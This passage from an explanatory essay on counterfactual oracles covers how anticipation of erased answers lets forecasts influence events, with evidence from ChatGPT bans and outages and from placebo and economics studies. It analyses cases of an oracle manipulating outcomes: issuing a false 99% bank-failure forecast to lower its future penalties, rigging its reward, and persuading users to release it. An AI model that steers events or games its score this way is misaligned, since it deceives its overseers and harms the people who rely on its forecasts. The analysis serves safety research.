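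The same thing can happen after ordinary erasures if they last long enough. A government that loses a twenty-year forecast and cannot ask again has time to commission another system. A ban on asking again would have to cover oracles that did not exist when the government agreed to it.

### Plans for the silence

In several *Contest* entries, the user promises to do some work if no answer arrives, and the oracle predicts the result of that work. A user who reads the answer then has the result without doing the work. The doctor's test of a treatment in erased episodes works the same way.

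- **A message to the past.** If the oracle stays silent, the user waits a week and then writes the message that would have been most useful to receive at the start of it. The message might contain scientific papers, the locations of disasters or lottery numbers.
- **A trial of research teams.** Armstrong imagines a million projects in AI safety that a funder might support. If the answer disappears, the funder picks two teams at random, supports them for a year and compares their work. The oracle predicts which team would most consistently beat the others.
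- **A commissioned book or screenplay.** The user commits to paying for a work that raises support for research on extending human life, and the oracle predicts its text.
- **A test message.** To find out how a target would react to a phishing message, which is a message designed to trick its recipient, the user really sends it in erased episodes.

In the other cases in this section, people's reaction to the silence made the erased world a worse guide to what the supervisor wanted to know. Here, the reaction is necessary, because if the funder does nothing after an erasure, there are no results to compare and the oracle has nothing to predict.

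Waiting left the oracle with fewer Alignment Forum posts to predict, but a plan can also fix this. If the forum paid a few researchers to start writing as soon as an erasure occurred, and set the deadline late enough for them to finish, the oracle could predict their posts no matter how many others waited.

These schemes depend on users keeping the promise, which becomes unattractive as soon as it applies. If supporting two teams for a year costs $2 million and 1% of answers are erased, the average cost is $20,000 per question. But a funder whose answer is erased has to pay the full $2 million without getting the oracle's advice. The money buys a training example for the oracle and a comparison of two random teams. A funder who might back out gives the oracle a reason to predict that nothing will happen. In the scheme with the message, if users often don't bother to write, and their messages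 differ a lot when they do, the oracle could end up predicting an empty page.

The person who carries out the plan also limits the quality of the answer. When a reader of *Contest* asked how an oracle could explain the importance of coffee to the US economy, another reader suggested having an expert write an essay in erased episodes and scoring the oracle's answer by its similarity to that essay. The second reader added that this would give only human levels of performance. The benefit is that whoever asks the question gets an essay without waiting for the expert to write one.

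Some plans require more questions to the oracle. In one entry, a person answers the erased question with the oracle's help on smaller questions, each of which may be split again. The participant who proposed it considered rewarding the oracle only when all the smaller answers had been erased too. Wei Dai pointed out that the person would then have to do all the work alone. If each question splits into three, five times over, there are 363 smaller questions. With every answer erased, the person would run out of time, and the oracle would have no useful answer to predict.

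### Evidence from a ban and from outages

Nobody has run a counterfactual oracle for real decisions, but people have often lost access to AI systems at short notice. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns on 1 April 2023 and lifted the block near the end of the month. Like a random erasure, the ban did not depend on what ChatGPT would have answered, so users could infer nothing about a particular answer from losing it.

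Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied over 36,000 programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They compared those in Italy with those in Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before Italy banned ChatGPT and the four after. Overall output did not change significantly, although Italian programmers became less likely to close issues (bug reports and other tasks). Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days after the ban, and the effect then shrank. They suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes may have been slowing these programmers down, or that it was a distraction.

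In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) studied 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal over four months and found that productivity fell by 6.4% during the ban. They also found that less experienced programmers gained the most productivity from ChatGPT, the opposite of Kreitmeir and Raschky's finding. The longer period suits research on programming better, because work can take weeks to appear, but it also leaves more time for something else to change in Italy. Early results from the ban were also unstable. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) reported that new software releases roughly halved in the first two working days, but they replaced that paper with the 2024 one.

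Many people tried to get round Italy's ban so they could ask again. Google searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped there within days, and so did the use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. People could also still ask rival chatbots such as Claude and Bard.

Outages come closer to random erasure because they are sudden and short. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, studied US share trading during ChatGPT outages. According to SMU, the Singapore university where they did the research, eight major outages occurred during trading hours between February and August 2023. They lasted about two hours on average, and trading volume fell significantly. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He) estimates that small investors traded 5.6% less by volume and made 6.3% fewer trades during outages.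 The estimates hold up when days with company news or major economic announcements are excluded.

Some of these investors were probably waiting for ChatGPT to come back. Waiting makes sense during an outage. After an erasure, the answer will never arrive, so an investor who learns of the erasure has no reason to keep waiting unless they plan to ask again.

The percentages are also of limited use here because they compare people who have lost an AI system with people who still have it. For an oracle, the relevant comparison is between people who asked and got no answer and people who never thought of asking, since that would show how far an erased episode differs from a world where nobody asked. For example, an investor who had never used ChatGPT might have traded at the normal rate during the same two hours.

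Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?* lists 22 incidents in the year to 3 September 2026, totaling 22 hours and 29 minutes of downtime. That is about a quarter of 1% of the year, so a ChatGPT user already gets no answer about a quarter as often as the user of an oracle with a 1% erasure rate.

When one service fails, people can usually turn to another, but sometimes several fail together. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a diary study of office workers who gave up language models for four days, mentions a November 2025 outage at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites. The outage disrupted services around the world, including ChatGPT. Schoon (2026) reported in *It's not just you; ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down* that all three were down at once on 3 September 2026. Tiwari (2026) reported in *Global AI Blackout* that there were over 35,000 complaints about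 ChatGPT in the United States and 2,800 in India.

For users of those three services, this worked like a shared draw, because their usual substitutes disappeared at the same time. If one company arranges an erasure for its own oracle, its competitors' models keep running, and anyone can get a second answer from them within minutes.

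## Whether the remaining influence lets a predictor steer events

News that a bank's supervisor has consulted an oracle may raise the bank's chance of failing from 2% to 12%, whatever the oracle answers. The consultation has then influenced the bank, but the oracle has not steered it, because an oracle can choose an answer for its effect on events only if different answers have different effects.

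### Why a constant shift gives no incentive

In the design by Armstrong and O'Rourke, the oracle's expected reward for the answer o is

P(E) · [g(o) + (m − o) · g′(o)]

where P(E) is the probability of erasure, g is the convex function behind the scoring rule, and m is the expected value of F in erased episodes. Anticipation can enter only through m. If people's reactions to the consultation move m from 2% to 12%, and do so for every possible answer, the bracket is highest at o = 12%, because the scoring rule is proper. The oracle still has exactly one best answer.

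The shift may reduce the oracle's reward. With squared error, its expected penalty in an erased episode is 0.0196 if the bank fails 2% of the time and 0.1056 if it fails 12% of the time. The oracle would score better if the bank were less likely to fail, but it has no way to bring that about. Answering "2%" would not reassure the treasurers who moved their deposits, because they never read the answer, and it would raise the expected penalty to 0.1156.

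The proof assumes that the draw is independent of the answer, that nobody can tamper with the scoring machine, and that the oracle maximises only its reward for the current episode. It also assumes that m is the same for every answer, which may be false if people can guess the answer.

### When guesses track the answer

Suppose depositors can put the supervisor's question to an identical copy of the oracle. They stay calm if the copy answers below 30% and run otherwise, so m is 2% for low answers and 99% for high ones. The self-consistent answers, 2% and 99%, have expected penalties of 0.0196 and 0.0099, the same as if the supervisor had published them. An oracle that took into account the link between its answer and the copy's would choose 99% because its expected penalty is lower.

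The oracle gains from steering depositors only if their guesses track its answer closely. Suppose depositors guess high with probability c when the oracle's answer is high, and guess low at all other times. For the sound bank, the oracle gains from a high answer only if c is above 99%. The threshold is 90% for a bank that fails 10% of the time when depositors are calm, and 76% for one that fails 20% of the time. Weaker banks are more exposed because it is harder to predict whether they will fail when depositors are calm, so a run improves the oracle's score by more.

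An oracle can exploit guesses about its answer only if they would still follow the answer when it departed from what the evidence suggests, as an identical copy's guesses would. Depositors and the oracle may both expect a bank to fail merely because both have seen the same alarming accounts. The oracle already has this information, so a different answer from it would be no sign that depositors had guessed differently. For the same reason, agreement between rival models is weak evidence that an oracle could exploit guesses.

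The choice of scoring rule also matters once m depends on the answer. The expected score of a self-consistent answer is g(m), so the oracle would favor the one with the highest g. With g(o) = o², the scores are 0.0004 for 2% and 0.98 for 99%, so the oracle would favor 99%. With g(o) = (1 − o)², they are 0.96 and 0.0001, so it would favor 2%, the answer under which the bank stays calm. Both rules reward truth equally well when the answer can't affect the outcome. A designer could use the second rule to protect the bank, but that would amount to giving the oracle a goal. Hudson and Treutlein warn in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that making an oracle choose the better outcome for humanity raises the alignment problem that oracles were meant to avoid, the same one raised by building an AI that acts directly.

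Even a constant average doesn't always prevent manipulation. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent about to play chess. A coin flip decides which side it plays, and it is rewarded if that side wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if its own side loses. White's victory is still rewarded half the time, so the average hasn't changed. But the agent has manipulated the process, because it can now earn its reward by losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues call a process "unriggable" if the agent cannot shift its average, and "uninfluenceable" if it depends only on facts outside the agent's control.

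An oracle could exploit a similar gap. Suppose that when the oracle answers 6, the guesses leave a company equally likely to earn 2 or 10, and when it answers 6.1, the guesses make the company certain to earn 6. The average profit is 6 either way, but the expected squared error is 16 for the true answer and 0.01 for the false one. This problem cannot arise if the guesses don't vary with the answer, because an unread answer then changes neither the average outcome nor the spread of outcomes.

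### Oracles that count causes and oracles that count evidence

Whether an oracle would exploit guesses that track its answer depends on how it reasons about that answer. Hudson and Treutlein distinguish causal oracles from acausal ones. A causal oracle considers only the effects of its answer, so it treats depositors' guesses as fixed and gives the best forecast for them. It answers 2% if they guess 2% and 99% if they guess 99%. It may therefore confirm a ruinous guess, but it doesn't choose what depositors guess.

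An acausal oracle also considers what its answer is evidence for. Whether it answers 99% or 2%, the depositors' copy has presumably given the same answer. It can therefore compare the two outcomes and choose the one that scores better, even though nobody sees its own answer.

The independence equation, E(F | E, o) = E(F | E), is true as a claim about what would happen if somebody replaced the stored answer with another, but false as a claim about what one can infer from the answer when depositors have a copy of the oracle. The no-incentive proof works for an acausal oracle only if the equation is true in the second sense. Everitt and colleagues' twin network does not show the difference, because its arrows run only from causes to effects, and an erased answer does not cause the copy's answer.

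Hudson and Treutlein hope that training will produce causal oracles by default. They point out that ordinary training data can't show whether it has, because causal and non-causal oracles behave identically on questions whose outcomes don't depend on the answer.

Training might also produce acausal behaviour in a system that never reasons about copies. Suppose a developer has the oracle try random answers and reinforces those that score well. If the depositors' copy makes the same random choices, a run happens whenever the oracle tries "99%", so that answer scores well. If the copy chooses independently, the depositors usually stay calm when the oracle tries "99%", and the answer incurs a penalty of about 0.96. If the developer instead moves each forecast towards the recorded outcome, training never rewards one self-consistent answer over another.

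### Oracles that care about later questions

An oracle that predicts what would happen if its answer were erased may still choose that answer for its effect on the real world. Hudson and Treutlein compare this to someone who is asked whether Harry Potter or Superman would win a fight, knows the fight is fictional, and still picks the answer that will impress their friends. They distinguish counterfactual oracles, which predict a world that their answers don't influence, from consequence-blind oracles, which ignore any relation between their answers and the world. In their view, predicting a counterfactual world makes an oracle safer only insofar as it makes the oracle consequence-blind.

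A consequence-blind oracle can still arrive at a self-consistent answer about the real world. It might model a copy of itself in that world, which models another copy, and so on until the answers stop changing. Hudson and Treutlein find this worrying because nobody knows which answer the oracle would reach, but they think such an oracle may be safer than one that picks its answer to suit an objective.

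They also distinguish myopic oracles, which optimize only the score of the current prediction, from non-myopic ones, which also optimize the scores of other predictions. A non-myopic oracle might try to bring about a rapid stream of easy questions, or no more questions, depending on how it adds up its scores. Anticipation gives it another way to steer events, because people learn from its published answers what to guess when the draw erases a later one.

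Suppose a non-myopic oracle falsely announces a 99% chance that a sound bank will fail. If people read this, the bank fails, and depositors at similar banks start to guess that the oracle's answer for their bank is 99% too. If the draw erases the announcement, the oracle's expected penalty is 0.94 higher than for the true answer, but its expected penalty on each later erased answer falls by 0.0097. These reductions offset the added penalty after about 100 further questions, or after only five if the banks have a 20% chance of failing when depositors are calm. Making erasures rarer hardly changes these numbers, because it reduces the expected loss and the expected gain in the same proportion.

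Hudson and Treutlein warn that an acausal oracle could behave like this even if it is myopic. It may accept a worse score on one question because its choice is evidence that its past and future versions make similar choices, which benefit it.

They think training will probably produce myopic oracles, but know of no way to guarantee or test this. They also suggest that an oracle may learn to report its honest estimate, since calculating which report would score best takes extra work and makes no difference in training. Such an oracle would have no preference between two self-consistent answers.

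### Drift without an aim

Retraining can move a predictor to a self-consistent answer even if it has no preferences, because the erased cases contain people's reactions to its earlier forecasts.

One way to tell this drift from steering is to consider what would happen if the scores of the two self-consistent answers were swapped. A steering oracle would change its answer, but retraining would end at the same answer as before, because the outcome depends on the depositors' first guess and not on the scores. By this test, drift is not steering. But a high first guess still ruins the bank, even if the oracle has no bad motives.

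Drift can turn into steering if somebody selects among the results. Suppose a developer trains twenty oracles in twenty regions and keeps the one with the lowest average penalty on erased cases. In one region, depositors happened to start with a high guess, so banks there fail reliably and the oracle's average penalty is 0.0099. In the others it is 0.0196. The developer therefore keeps the oracle from the region where banks fail. This selects an oracle for the effects of its answers, even though none of the twenty was optimizing for bank failures.

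*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the answer is erased only in a "planning world", a model that the oracle uses to work out its answer. In reality, people can always read the answer. Because there are no real erased cases, people's reactions can't contaminate them. But the model still has to represent how people behave without an answer, and it would presumably have to learn this from a world where they always get one.

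### Consequence-invariant training

Bengio and colleagues try to prevent a predictor from acquiring a stake in events by restricting how developers train it. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, an explanation by the organisation behind the design, illustrates the danger with a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then throws the game. The design has four main parts:

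- **A fixed dataset.** Each training run uses only records that exist when it starts. The target for each question is the probability that follows from those records and a prior, so nothing that happens after release can change it.
- **No reward for consequences.** The training objective, the updates and the choice among saved versions must not depend on the actual, predicted or desired effects of releasing an answer.
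- **Released answers as interventions.** The predictor learns to answer questions such as "How likely is failure if the system releases the figure 40%?" Its model treats the release as a cause of later events and not as evidence about earlier ones. No learning signal flows back from these effects.
- **Explicit rules for choosing.** If several answers are self-consistent, code outside the predictor picks one by written criteria that people can audit, such as lower predicted harm. If none is, the code can release the answer that comes closest.

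Bengio and colleagues also give a formal definition of consequence-invariance. Roughly, if two possible futures are equally likely in the prior and swapping them changes nothing else that matters, training must treat them alike. They illustrate the idea with a marker that moves left or right along a number line. If the forecast chance of a step to the right is between 25% and 75%, the true chance equals the forecast. Any forecast in that range is therefore accurate, so a predictor could bring the marker to position 5 by forecasting 75% when the marker is left of 5 and 25% when it is right of 5.

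An invariant predictor can't do this, because left and right are mirror images. If it pulls the marker to the right at position −3, it must pull the marker equally hard to the left at position 3. But it could still pull the marker towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. This protection seems weaker for a bank, because failure and survival are not mirror images. Safety in that case depends mostly on the ban on rewarding consequences.

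These restrictions address several of the problems above. Treating a release as an intervention rules out acausal reasoning in the question itself, since setting the released figure to 99% doesn't imply that a depositor's copy gave the same answer. Drift doesn't occur within one training run, because new reactions can't enter the data. The ban on selecting by consequences also applies to the developer with twenty oracles.

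But a predictor with no stake in the bank would still forecast 12% if asking the question had raised the risk to 12%. The restrictions also don't prove that training never produces a predictor with its own aim. Bengio and colleagues bound the probability of a dangerous predictor by multiplying the share of such predictors among random ones with similar accuracy by the factor by which training could increase that share. They argue that the product is small, but acknowledge that neither quantity can be computed directly in practice.

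### What later training runs inherit

Bengio and colleagues allow developers to add the observed effects of released answers to the dataset for a later training run. If depositors rushed to withdraw their money after last year's system released a figure of 40%, this year's predictor learns from that. It may then correctly expect depositors to panic when they hear that another question has been asked. Drift then occurs between training runs instead of within one.

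The later predictor has an advantage over a simple oracle whose data records only whether each bank failed. Its dataset can record the forecast, the withdrawals and the bank's accounts as separate dated facts, so the predictor may be able to learn that the forecast caused the failure if it has enough cases to compare.

The ban on selection is also harder to follow between training runs than within them. A company that discontinues a predictor because its published forecasts proved inaccurate has selected by consequences, even if every training run followed the rules. The safety argument also covers only one predictor at a time. Bengio and colleagues leave interacting predictors, such as two firms' oracles that respond to each other's forecasts, to future work.

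Heitzig would replace the audited choice among self-consistent answers with a fixed calculation. If the response to forecasts is smooth and never falls as the forecast rises, the oracle reports a range. One end is the no-information baseline, and the other is the self-consistent answer someone would reach by starting from that baseline and asking repeatedly.

However, anticipation affects the baseline. If depositors ignore the question, the sound bank's baseline chance of failure is 2%, and the calculation returns 2%. If news of the question alone raises that chance to 40%, the calculation returns a range of 40% to 99%. Publishing this range would probably cause a run, even though nobody has chosen a ruinous forecast.

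Raymond D argued more broadly that an earlier paper on the same programme drew too sharp a line between systems with and without agency. The paper contrasted a chess-playing AI, which prefers winning, with a classifier, which has no preference. But a classifier that rates chess moves becomes a player if somebody makes the moves it rates highest. Similarly, a forecast works much like a decision if depositors always act on it. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) partly answers the criticism by describing agency as a matter of degree, but it keeps a similar contrast between a chess engine and a classifier.

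The design still lacks experimental support. Fornasiere and colleagues propose asking the predictor during training how likely an event would be if it gave the answer q, for various values of q, but they say that evaluating such questions accurately is an open problem. Heitzig raises a related difficulty, which is that the oracle can learn only from the outcome that follows the answer it actually gives. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous predictors among many of similar accuracy. Finding many would refute their assumption, but the search could not prove it.

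### How much the remaining influence matters

The case for ignoring anticipation is strongest for the danger that most concerned Armstrong and O'Rourke, an oracle that persuades its users to release it. People can't guess a cunning ten-page letter the way they can guess a percentage, so if the letter is erased, their vague expectations of it are of little use to the oracle. With numerical forecasts, a myopic causal oracle gains nothing from people's guesses, and an acausal one gains only if the guesses track its answer closely. The remaining problem is an error in the forecast, which users can try to estimate and correct.

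On the other side, Armstrong and O'Rourke assume an arbitrarily intelligent oracle, because a design that is safe in the hardest case should also be safe in easier ones. By that standard, they can't assume that the oracle ignores what its answer is evidence for. If people have a copy of the oracle, they can also read whatever letter it would have written. Erasure was meant to prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, but after retraining, a guess about an unread forecast can still ruin a bank.

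The first view seems right for a private, myopic oracle that learns by fitting its forecasts to the outcomes of erased episodes. The second is more convincing for a model that anybody can use. A developer can make it much harder for guesses to track the answer by keeping the model away from people who would act on its forecasts. Drift could still happen, because it only requires people to remember last month's forecast.

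## How the effect of anticipation could be measured

Nobody has measured how much weight people give to a guess about an oracle's answer, or how many wait for the answer. Researchers could not learn this from the oracle's own records, because people know about the consultation whether its answer is erased or published. Medical researchers have a similar problem, because a patient who receives a painkiller usually knows it, and both the drug and the knowledge can relieve pain.

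### Drugs given without the patient's knowledge

In an open-hidden design, all patients get the same drug, but only some know when they are getting it. The others might get it unannounced from an automatic pump. *Overt versus covert treatment for pain, anxiety, and Parkinson's disease* reports that drugs work less well when patients don't know they are getting them. It attributes the difference to the placebo effect, even though nobody in these experiments receives a placebo.

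The review *Justice for Placebo* describes an experiment with 42 patients who had just had chest surgery. All received the same infusion of morphine, and an hour later those who knew about it were in less pain than those who didn't. The researchers also stopped the infusions and told only some of the patients. Ten hours later, 14 of the patients who were told had asked for more morphine, compared with six of those who weren't.

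*The effect of treatment expectation on drug efficacy* tested remifentanil, a strong opioid, on healthy volunteers while a device applied constant heat to their skin. Relias Media's *Ya Gotta Believe* gives the average pain ratings:

- 66 with no drug
- 55 with the drug, when volunteers did not know they were receiving it
- 39 with the same dose, when they knew
- 64 with the same dose, when they believed that it had stopped

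The drug lowered the rating by 11 points when the volunteers did not know they were receiving it and by 27 points when they did. The drug had almost no effect when they wrongly believed that the infusion was over.

A later experiment with remifentanil complicates this result. *Opioid analgesia alters corticospinal coupling along the descending pain system* compared people who were certain of receiving the drug with people who thought they had a 50% chance, and found no difference in pain relief. One explanation it offers is that a 50% chance raises expectations about as high as they can go. If the same is true of oracles, a rumour that the supervisor may have consulted one could affect depositors as much as an announcement that it had.

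### Adding a placebo

None of the four ratings covers people who expect the drug but don't get it. Without that case, researchers can't tell whether expectation relieves pain by itself or makes the drug work better. The balanced placebo design adds that case. Researchers tell people either that they are getting the drug or that they are not, then give it to half of each group.

Lund, Vase and colleagues (2014), in *Randomised Controlled Trials May Underestimate Drug Effects*, injected painful salt water into the jaw muscles of 46 volunteers, four times each. Two of the injections contained the anaesthetic lidocaine. The researchers announced a painkiller for one of these two and for one of the two without lidocaine. They scored pain by its intensity and duration together:

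| | Reduction in pain score |
|---|---|
| Painkiller announced but not given | 1,626 |
| Painkiller given but not announced | 4,653 |
| Painkiller announced and given | 5,455 |

If the two effects added up, the last figure would be 6,279. Expectation reduced the score by 1,626 without the drug, but by only about 800 with it. An ordinary trial, which subtracts the placebo result from the result of the announced drug, would put the drug's effect at 3,829, which is 18% too low. The evidence that the effects do not add up was only just statistically significant. *Placebo effects in analgesia*, a review in German, calls the question open because some studies found that expectation and drug reinforce each other and others found that they overlap.

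An erased answer is like a placebo if people know about the consultation, since they know that somebody sought an answer but never learn what it was. A secret consultation is like a hidden dose, except that a hidden drug can work on patients who never learn of it, while an answer has to reach somebody who acts on it. If the supervisor publishes the answer, people learn that the consultation took place. The match is closer if the supervisor reads the answer alone and quietly arranges a loan for the bank.

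A visible erasure also differs from a placebo, because patients on a placebo think the drug is working, whereas depositors who hear of an erasure know that no answer is coming. These depositors are more like the patients who knew their morphine had stopped.

### When people see a policy coming

Economists usually cannot hide a policy from the people it affects. They often estimate its effect by difference-in-differences, which compares the change in places that adopted the policy with the change over the same period in places that did not. The estimate is wrong if people react before the policy starts, because the "before" figure then already contains part of the effect. Researchers therefore assume that people do not react early, an assumption called "no anticipation".

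Abbring and van den Berg (2003), in *The Nonparametric Identification of Treatment Effects in Duration Models*, formally defined this assumption for treatments whose timing matters. An earlier working paper, *Dynamically Assigned Treatments* (2002), explains it with an unemployed person who may be sent on a training course. The person's behaviour before the course must not depend on when the course takes place. Someone who knows that it starts next month may stop looking for work, and a researcher who uses the month before the course as the baseline would then misjudge the effect of the training. Johansson and Lee, in *On Nonparametric Identification of Treatment Effects in Duration Models*, dispute the main mathematical result of the 2003 paper, but the problem with the baseline doesn't depend on that result.

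Formal versions of the no-anticipation assumption often state that a future treatment has no effect on earlier outcomes. Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud (2025), in *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies*, point out that this is trivially true, because causes come before their effects. Researchers are actually worried about the effect of the plan to introduce the treatment. Piccininni and colleagues therefore represent the plan and the treatment by separate variables, and assume that the plan has no effect on outcomes before the treatment starts. For an oracle, the publicised consultation is the plan and the release of the answer is the treatment.

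Fenaroli (2026), in *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations*, gives a formula for the error:

true effect = estimate + anticipation − difference in trends

Here, "anticipation" is the effect that the coming policy had in the baseline period, and "difference in trends" is how far the two groups would have diverged without the policy. If a policy raises an outcome by 10 in total, and 4 of that increase comes before the policy starts, a comparison with the period just before the start shows an increase of only 6.

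Malani and Reif (2015), in *Interpreting Pre-trends as Anticipation*, studied US states that limited punitive damages, extra sums courts award to punish serious misconduct. Such limits make it less risky to practise medicine. Using annual counts of doctors in high-risk specialties from 1980 to 2001, they found that the counts began to rise well before states adopted the limits. In their preferred analysis, they estimated that the limits raised the number of these doctors by 1.1% when they ignored anticipation and by 1.5% to 2.6% when they allowed for it.

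Doctors could have anticipated the limits. Malani and Reif found 84 articles that mentioned "tort reform" in two Pennsylvania newspapers before the state adopted its limit in January 1997. But they acknowledge that they cannot cleanly distinguish anticipation from the possibility that states adopted limits for reasons connected with the supply of doctors. The differences between their estimates were not statistically significant. Allowing each state its own trend had a larger effect, reducing one estimate from 4.5% to 0.6%. *Damage Caps and the Labor Supply of Physicians* (2016) studied limits on a different kind of damages, which nine states adopted between 2002 and 2005, and found no evidence that they increased the total number of doctors. The example shows how anticipation can distort an estimate, but it is weak evidence of how much it did so here.

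Anticipation can also make an estimate too high. Fenaroli studied spending on prescription drugs around the time Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, began to cover them. The government had announced the change two years earlier, and some people seem to have put off buying drugs until the coverage began. The delay lowered spending in the baseline period and exaggerated the increase afterwards. Waiting for an oracle's answer could have the same effect. If investors hold back until a forecast is published and then invest all at once, the forecast will seem to have attracted money that would have come anyway.

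A common solution is to decide when anticipation could have begun and use an earlier period as the baseline. This requires the two groups to have been on the same trend for longer. Fenaroli instead calculates how much anticipation and how large a difference in trends would overturn a conclusion. In the Medicare case, allowing for anticipation weakened the conclusion that spending rose, but the conclusion still held if the difference in trends was no larger than the largest one before the policy.

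### Four groups of companies

Whoever runs an oracle can do something that these economists could not, which is to decide at random who hears about a consultation. The experiment would work like this:

1. Researchers secretly ask the oracle about every company in the sample and store the answers.
2. They announce the consultation for a random half of the companies and keep it hidden for the other half.
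3. When the answers are due, they release a random share of them in each half and erase the rest.
4. At the end of the period, they compare average profits in the four groups.

The oracle answers before the researchers assign the groups, so its answers can't differ systematically between them.

The table gives results from the earlier model, in which people act on guesses, for a company that would earn 6 if left alone. People give a guess half the weight of a published forecast (λ = 0.5), and their guesses match the oracle's answer of 7.29.

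| | Answer erased | Answer released |
|---|---|---|
| **Consultation hidden** | 6.00 | 8.57 |
| **Consultation known** | 7.29 | 8.57 |

A publicised consultation with a released answer raises profit by 2.57 in total. Anticipation produces half of this increase, since profit is already 7.29 when people know about the consultation but never see the answer. Comparing only erased with released answers after publicised consultations would capture the rise from 7.29 to 8.57 but miss the effect of anticipation. An ordinary counterfactual oracle allows only this comparison because it has no hidden consultations.

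Anticipation makes up half of the effect when λ is 0.5 because, in this model, a correct guess has λ times the effect of a published forecast. The experiment therefore measures λ directly if guesses are correct. If they are wrong, anticipation's share of the effect differs from λ. For example, when people guess 6 and the oracle answers 6.9, profit is 6.9 after an erasure and 8.34 after a release, so anticipation makes up only 38% of the effect although λ is still 0.5. Researchers would therefore also have to ask people what they guess. Malani and Reif recommend the same for policy studies, in which expectations are usually unobserved.

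In the model, the two released groups earn the same because profit depends only on the forecast once it is published. Real companies might differ. Suppose investors hold back money while they wait for the forecast, so the company loses an order. Publishing the forecast doesn't bring the order back, and the company earns less than it would have if the forecast had come as a surprise. A gap between the two released groups would therefore show the lasting effects of waiting.

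This experiment needs less deception than its medical counterpart. *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* notes that the balanced placebo design deceives people in two of its four groups. With an oracle, researchers must keep some consultations secret but never have to announce one that did not take place.

### Choosing the companies and the erasure rate

If people know that the researchers chose the companies by lottery, the experiment measures the effects of attention, waiting and guessing, but not the effect of learning that a supervisor is worried. To include that effect, the supervisor could list the banks it wants to ask about, and the researchers could choose at random which of those questions to announce. This also ensures that they compare similar banks. But announcing a real concern about a fragile bank could cause a run, so the experiment would be easier to justify with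 companies, or with participants trading for small sums in a laboratory.

The erasure rate is a harder problem. Suppose that profits vary for other reasons with a standard deviation of 5. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.29 at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 240 companies in each of the two groups they compare. If they erase only 1% of answers, they have to publicise about 24,000 consultations to get 240 erased answers.

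They could erase half of the answers instead, but people would then have less reason to wait. In the earlier example of companies that can delay a project, the share that wait for a perfect oracle would fall from 79% to 40%. An experiment with many erasures would therefore underestimate how much people wait for an oracle whose answers are rarely erased.

Medical researchers often put each person through several conditions so that they need fewer participants, as Lund and colleagues did. *A novel provocation protocol to identify nocebo effects in clinical practice* even adapts the balanced placebo design to a single patient. This works if each treatment wears off before the next one, and Lund and colleagues allowed two hours between the second and third injections. Investors, however, can remember a published forecast for months and use it to guess the next one, so a company that has been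 in a group with released forecasts is no longer suitable for a group with hidden ones.

### What a hidden consultation cannot hide

The hidden group is meant to show what happens when nobody asks the oracle. But people who know that the oracle exists may suspect that somebody has asked it about any given company. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance of this, and give their guesses a fifth of the usual weight. A company in the hidden, erased group then earns 6.26, and the measured effect of anticipation is 1.03 instead of 1.29. If people assume that the oracle is answering questions about every company, the hidden company also earns 7.29, and the measured effect is zero even though anticipation has raised every company's profits.

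Abbring and van den Berg distinguish anticipation of a particular treatment from what they call the ex ante effect of a programme, which arises because people know that they might be selected. They note that one way to measure this effect is to compare a world that has the programme with one that doesn't. For an oracle, that would mean collecting data before it is introduced, or in a country where nobody has access to it. Hidden-treatment studies in medicine have a similar limit. According to *Novel study designs to investigate the placebo response*, patients in these studies have to know beforehand that they will receive the drug, though not when.

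Companies can also affect one another. If investors sell shares in hidden companies to buy shares in a publicised one, the hidden companies do worse than they would have without the experiment. If this lowers a hidden company's profit from 6 to 5.5, the effect of anticipation appears to be 1.79. The forecast for one company may also help people guess the forecast for a competitor. Researchers can reduce both problems by assigning whole industries or regions to the same group, but this leaves far fewer independent comparisons, so a thousand companies in twenty industries may provide little more information than twenty companies would.

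Whoever asks the question knows that they asked it. If a company asks an oracle whether to launch a project, an experiment cannot hide the consultation from the company's managers. Somebody else could ask on the company's behalf and tell only some of the managers, but those managers may be less inclined to wait than managers who wanted an answer enough to ask for it. With banks, a research team could ask the questions without telling the supervisor, but the experiment would then miss anything the supervisor does because it has asked, such as postponing an inspection until the answer arrives.

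### Experiments with AI predictions

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on AI forecasts with all four groups. The closest is *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026), a study of how people behave when they believe an AI has predicted their choice but do not know what it predicted.

Participants in two studies could take either two boxes or only the second. The first always contained $1. The second contained $3 if an AI had predicted that the participant would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more. Other participants had the same choice, but a random device determined the contents. In the first study, with 200 people, 41% took only the second box when they thought an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26% when the device was random. In the second,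 with 601 people, the figures were 42% to 45% with the AI and 15% with the random device.

The participants saw no prediction before choosing, and no AI had tried to make one. Merely believing that a prediction existed changed many participants' choices. Those who took one box may have been reasoning like an acausal oracle, treating their own choice as evidence of what the AI had predicted.

This is good evidence that an unread prediction can influence people, but it doesn't show how strongly depositors or investors would react. The prediction was about the participants and determined how much money was in the box, so they had a reason to care about it even if they never read it. An erased forecast about a bank has no such effect on depositors' money. The experiment also had no group whose choices an AI predicted in secret and no group that saw the prediction before choosing, so it can't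 show how much of a prediction's total effect comes from anticipation.

Predictions by human experts also produce the effect. In a third study, 303 people read about hypothetical decisions, such as whether to attend a job interview when another employer had already tried to predict whether they would. They gave up the extra option in 11% of cases when there was no prediction, 27% when an AI had made one and 37% when a human expert had.

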